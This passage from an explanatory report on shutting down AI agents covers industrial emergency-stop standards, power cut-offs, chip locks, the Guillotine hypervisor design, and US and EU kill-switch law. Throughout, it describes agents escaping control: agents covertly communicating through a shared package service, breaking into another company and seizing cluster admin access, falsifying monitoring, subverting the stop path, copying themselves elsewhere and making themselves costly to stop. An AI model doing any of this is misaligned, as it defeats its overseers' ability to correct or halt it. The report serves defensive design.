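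| Protection | Restrains outsiders' text | Restrains the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and markers in the prompt | Unreliably | No |
| A plan fixed before reading data | Yes, apart from the choice between planned steps | No, because the agent writes the plan |
| Integrity labels | Yes, until somebody endorses the data | No, because decisions based on trusted input count as trusted |
| Confidentiality labels | Yes, on the paths they track | Yes, on the paths they track |
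| Permissions checked outside the model | Yes | Yes, if the agent cannot reach the check |

The LLMbda theorem assumes nothing about what text the model produces, so confidentiality labels restrain the agent regardless of that text. A model that tried to publish a secret through a tracked tool would fail. The theorem does not cover paths outside the interpreter.

A second model used as the final check can fail in the same ways as the first. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that determined attackers can always get past a probabilistic component, and that AI agents given a security role may themselves try to evade the policy.

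### A shared package service

During OpenAI's security evaluations in 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared service for installing software packages as a storage channel to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what the signs meant. By the time OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, the agents had broken into another company's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

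The assumption that a service for fetching software carried no data between the agents using it was false. Under Rushby's conditions for permission tables, a policy that isolates two agents is inconsistent with a service that both can read from and write to. Labels inside each agent's interpreter would have revealed the inconsistency only if they also tracked data through the service.

The observation path also failed. While the people with the authority to send a stop command did not understand the evidence, they would not have sent one, even if the command had been perfectly isolated.

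### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A stop command should therefore take effect without the model reading it. For the maintenance agent, the command can go to the program that schedules its jobs and to the service that issues its credentials. A text message can still warn the agent, as long as the shutdown follows at a fixed time regardless of how the agent replies.

The software that carries the command also has to run outside the agent's environment. An administrator of a cluster can usually stop or alter what runs on it, so control software on a cluster that the agent might take over is not isolated from the agent. Nor is it isolated if it and the agent depend on the same package service, shared disk or login system. The stopping mechanism should treat everything the agent produces as untrusted, including plans it made from trusted requests.

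Killing one process may not be enough. Agents in the OpenAI incident could pick up work where others had left off, so a stop has to cover every agent with access to the shared service, and engineers have to clear what the agents stored there before restarting any of them.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. The pause rule reduces the time lost to indecision, but agents work fast enough to do a great deal in half an hour, and the pause still needs a command path that the agents cannot reach.

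## Stopping the machine from outside: safety circuits, power and chip locks

Factories needed emergency stops that bypass the controller long before AI agents existed. The computer that moves a robot arm can crash while the arm is swinging, so the emergency stop has to work without that computer. Engineers have written standards for these stops, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

### What an emergency stop has to do

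IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then removes it.
- **Category 2** slows the machine down under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A companion standard, ISO 13850, also requires it to override the machine's other functions and stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

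The switch with the two-tick timer was a category 1 stop. Typing "stop" into an agent's conversation is at best category 2, because an agent that obeys still has its power and credentials. Factories use category 2 stops for routine pauses but not for emergencies.

A category 1 stop is weak if the controller that slows the machine also determines when the power is cut. Engineers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed period, even if the controller is still driving the motor.

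### From a lost signal to a halted machine

A fail-safe stop happens when a signal ends. On a typical machine, it works like this:

1. A small current flows through closed contacts in the stop button to a safety relay. As long as it flows, the machine may run.
2. Somebody presses the button, which forces the contacts apart and interrupts the current. A cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect.
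3. The relay needs the current to stay closed, so it springs open.
4. This releases two contactors, which are heavy switches placed one after the other on the motor's power line. Either can cut the power alone, so the stop still works if one of them has welded shut.
5. The motor loses power. A brake that needed electricity to stay open clamps shut, and the machine halts.

This design solves a problem with one-way optical links, where a broken fibre blocks every copy of a stop command. If the fibre carries a "keep running" signal instead, the machine stops when the fibre breaks. An agent that jams the line would only stop itself. To stay on against the operator's wishes, it would have to produce a valid signal, so the designers' main task is to prevent that.

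The drawback is false stops. Suppose a signal arrives every second and one in a thousand is lost at random. A machine that stops at the first gap will stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, false stops fall to about one every 30 years, but a real stop takes up to about three seconds to begin.

### Separate sensors and separate logic

Chemical plants usually have two control systems. The first runs the process, and the second, a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down when it detects one of a few dangerous conditions. IEC 61511, the standard for these safety systems, requires enough separation that the ordinary control system cannot compromise them.

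Suppose a control system overfills a tank once every ten years on average, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose they share a level sensor, and a third of the overfillings happen because that sensor sticks at "half full". The safety system then gets the same false reading and does nothing, so the tank overflows about once in 30 years.

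US nuclear regulations contain a similar rule, General Design Criterion 24, which separates a reactor's protection system from its control systems. The two may share a component only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after that component failed. The rule also limits connections between them. Criterion 23 adds that the protection system must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state when, for example, it loses power. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, which fall into the core when the current stops.

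These rules don't require strict noninterference. A controller that lets the pressure rise too far will trigger the safety system, as it should:

controller → pressure → separate sensor → safety logic → valve

As in intransitive noninterference, the controller's influence has to pass through a named intermediary, in this case pressure. This works because pressure is easy to measure and the danger level is known in advance. Some of an AI agent's activity, such as its spending or network traffic, can also be measured, and a simple device could cut the agent off at a fixed limit. But the device might not stop the agent from deleting the wrong database, since that could leave both measurements unchanged.

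The calculation for the tank also treats failures as accidents. Someone who wants the tank to overflow will look for the shared sensor.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the computers that ran the process, but engineers programmed them from a workstation that was reachable from the plant's wider network. The intruders got to the controllers through that workstation.

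The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but it had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming. The plant's independence therefore depended on a network boundary and the position of that switch.

The intrusion was discovered because the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down. Their fail-safe design worked only because the malicious software had a fault. Without that fault, the controllers might have kept reporting that all was well during a real emergency.

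Afterwards, the manufacturer and government agencies urged plants to put safety controllers on their own isolated network and to keep the programming workstation off every other network. They also told operators to leave the key in the locked position except during planned changes, and to set an alarm for any other position. A network message cannot turn a physical key, so this protection does not depend on the plant's software, but it does depend on people following the rule.

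An AI company would repeat the plant's mistake if it ran its stop mechanism on a dedicated computer but let engineers update that computer from the network where the agent works.

### Cutting the power to a data centre

The bluntest way to stop an AI agent is to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine whether US authorities could do this to a system whose developer had lost control of it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could act quickly within the law. They place disconnection from the grid last in a series of six responses:

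| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and withdraw its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
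| Order others to cut the network | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

Officials first have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are more possible sites, and they are smaller and harder to spot. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of the difficulty. Perez notes that the victim, Hugging Face, stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

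Even at the right building, cutting the grid connection may not shut the computers down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) specifies that both the main and backup supplies must be cut. It also warns that unplugging a whole site harms any important non-AI computing there, which is a reason to house AI and non-AI computing separately. If they share a site, operators could unplug only the AI servers and prove it with cameras or inspections.

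The legal delay may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that electricity law has no procedure for an urgent disconnection of this kind. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

The breakers and switches needed to cut power already exist, but there is no fast way to order their use. Colgan and colleagues diagnose this problem but don't offer a solution. The remaining shared component is the computer network that carries evidence to the decision-makers and orders to the site. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent could falsify the monitoring data or compromise the systems that would carry the order. Having a technician pull a breaker by hand avoids the compromised systems but doesn't protect against falsified data.

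### Chips that need permission to run

A chip lock would apply the fail-safe principle to the processor. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small "security blocks" spread across a chip would each control some essential operation, such as part of its addition circuitry. A block works only while it has an allowance:

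1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

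The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie designed the lock to stop people from using stolen or diverted chips, and it would be slow as an emergency stop. The proposal recommends licences that last for days, so that a network fault does not shut down legitimate users. The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so an agent running at a tenth of full speed could make one day's allowance last ten days. But even a brief power cut would reset the allowance to zero. Withholding licences and briefly cutting the power would therefore work better together than either would alone.

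The agent could control every computer between the chip and the authoriser and still be unable to forge a licence. The shared component is the authoriser, and anyone who steals its signing keys can issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each one. The authoriser also decides whether to renew a licence, and if its information comes from the chip's owner, an agent that deceives the owner will get its licence renewed.

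No chip is known to contain such blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. Some of the necessary features already exist in the H100, which has keys fused in at manufacture and checks that its firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip, carries a valid signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that existing chips with such features could support a firmware version of licensing within a year. Petrie, who worked on both designs, considers the firmware version more vulnerable to physical attack because it has single points of failure.

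### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the means of stopping a model into the computer that runs it. A hypervisor normally shares processor cores with the virtual machines it manages, which is how flaws such as VMScape arise. Guillotine would give the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no wiring from the model's cores to either. Private connections would let the hypervisor pause a model core, read its memory or turn it off.

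A control console run by seven administrators sits above the hypervisor. The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange a "heartbeat" signal. If either side stops receiving it, the system powers down all the cores and physically disconnects the power and network cables. More extreme settings damage the cables or destroy the equipment by fire or flooding.

Tightening the isolation takes votes from three of the seven administrators, and relaxing it takes five. An agent must therefore persuade five administrators to get its restrictions relaxed. It must also persuade five to block further restrictions, because any three it hasn't persuaded can still vote to impose them. Three mistaken or manipulated administrators can cause an unnecessary shutdown, but Mickens and colleagues intended this bias towards safety.

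The model still has to go through the hypervisor to use a network or a graphics processor. It writes a request in memory that the two share, then interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often the model can send interrupts, so it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor. But the hypervisor must still process input that the model has written, and a fault in how it handles requests could let the model take control of it. A compromised hypervisor could keep sending a normal heartbeat, which shows that the connection works but not that the software sending it can be trusted.

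The decision to raise an alarm depends on a "misbehavior detector", which the design treats as a black box. Guillotine can give the detector far more information than a dashboard could, including the model's internal state, but it does not solve the problem of interpreting that information.

Mickens and colleagues present a design for Guillotine but report no implementation. They recommend formally verifying the hypervisor in the style of seL4, but have not done so. The design needs new processors, so a company could not install it on its existing servers.

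### Copies beyond the switch

Each of these mechanisms stops only the hardware it is connected to, so a proof that the agent cannot affect the switch on one server does not cover a copy of the agent running on another.

If an agent is running at 100 sites and each site's switch independently works 99% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that people know about all 100 sites. The agent would keep running at any site they missed, however reliable the switches were at the others.

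Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Isolation therefore has to be in place before the shutdown and cover the ways an agent could leave, including its network access, its ability to rent computers and its access to the files that make up its model.

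Chip locks have an advantage here, because a locked chip stops wherever it is. Petrie chose a permission signal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations. But locks don't work on chips made without them, and by Ansari's figures those chips would remain common for years. A lock also doesn't distinguish a rogue copy from any other program on the chip, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models.

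### When stopping costs too much

An operator also has to be willing to use the switch. Suppose any shutdown, justified or not, would cost a company $5 million, and failing to stop a real fault would cost $200 million. The company should stop the agent if it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. If the agent later takes over payroll and deliveries, a shutdown might cost $100 million, and the threshold would rise to 50% even though the switch is just as reliable as before.

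An agent could raise this threshold on purpose by making itself hard to replace. This is why Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires that stopping the agent do no harm on average. More often, companies will raise the threshold by giving a useful agent more work. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is easy to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it, because a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position and its operations.

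Coarse controls also make stopping an AI system more disruptive. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until July. A company can reduce the disruption by building switches that affect only one agent or one permission, and by keeping a backup that can take over the stopped agent's work. Regular drills would show whether the backup works.

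### What the two laws require

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 Perez kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while systems that caused informational or economic harm mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority to act.

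U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9917, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act address these gaps differently.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure |
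| What has to be possible | Stopping the model, cutting off users, shutting the system down | Interrupting the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state |
| Who may order a stop | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident | The people assigned to oversee the system can interrupt it, but the article gives no authority an emergency power |
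| Isolation from the AI system | Not required | Not required |

The bill defines two kinds of interference as incidents: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a system's concealment of its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The company then has 15 days to report the incident. But no clause requires a design that prevents interference, so a company could comply even if its shutdown program ran on the same cluster as the agent. A technical defect that breaches the bill's requirements does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery.

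Two other provisions could weaken the bill. The first excludes anything that happens during structured testing from the definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents began their July attack during a test, so the company might argue that the exclusion applied. The bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments. The second provision requires a company that receives an emergency order to notify users as soon as practicable. The bill doesn't say that the stop must come first, so an agent that reads its user's email could learn of the order before it takes effect.

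Article 14 covers resistance in less detail. It allows providers to build oversight measures into the AI system itself rather than isolate them from it. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system, not attempts by the system to escape control. Perez adds that Article 14 does not specify what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The article would probably not apply to the maintenance agent unless the software the agent maintains falls into a high-risk category.

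Neither text therefore goes as far as the Singapore Consensus' principle that an agent must be unable to tamper with its controls. Regulators could still add isolation through detailed rules. The bill requires the Secretary to issue rules on shutdown capability every year and to publish voluntary standards, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act.

The bill is not yet law. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. Congress records. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, its sponsor, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*,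 found no timetable for a vote.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems only from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Where a postponement applies, providers do not yet have to supply a stop button, protected or not.
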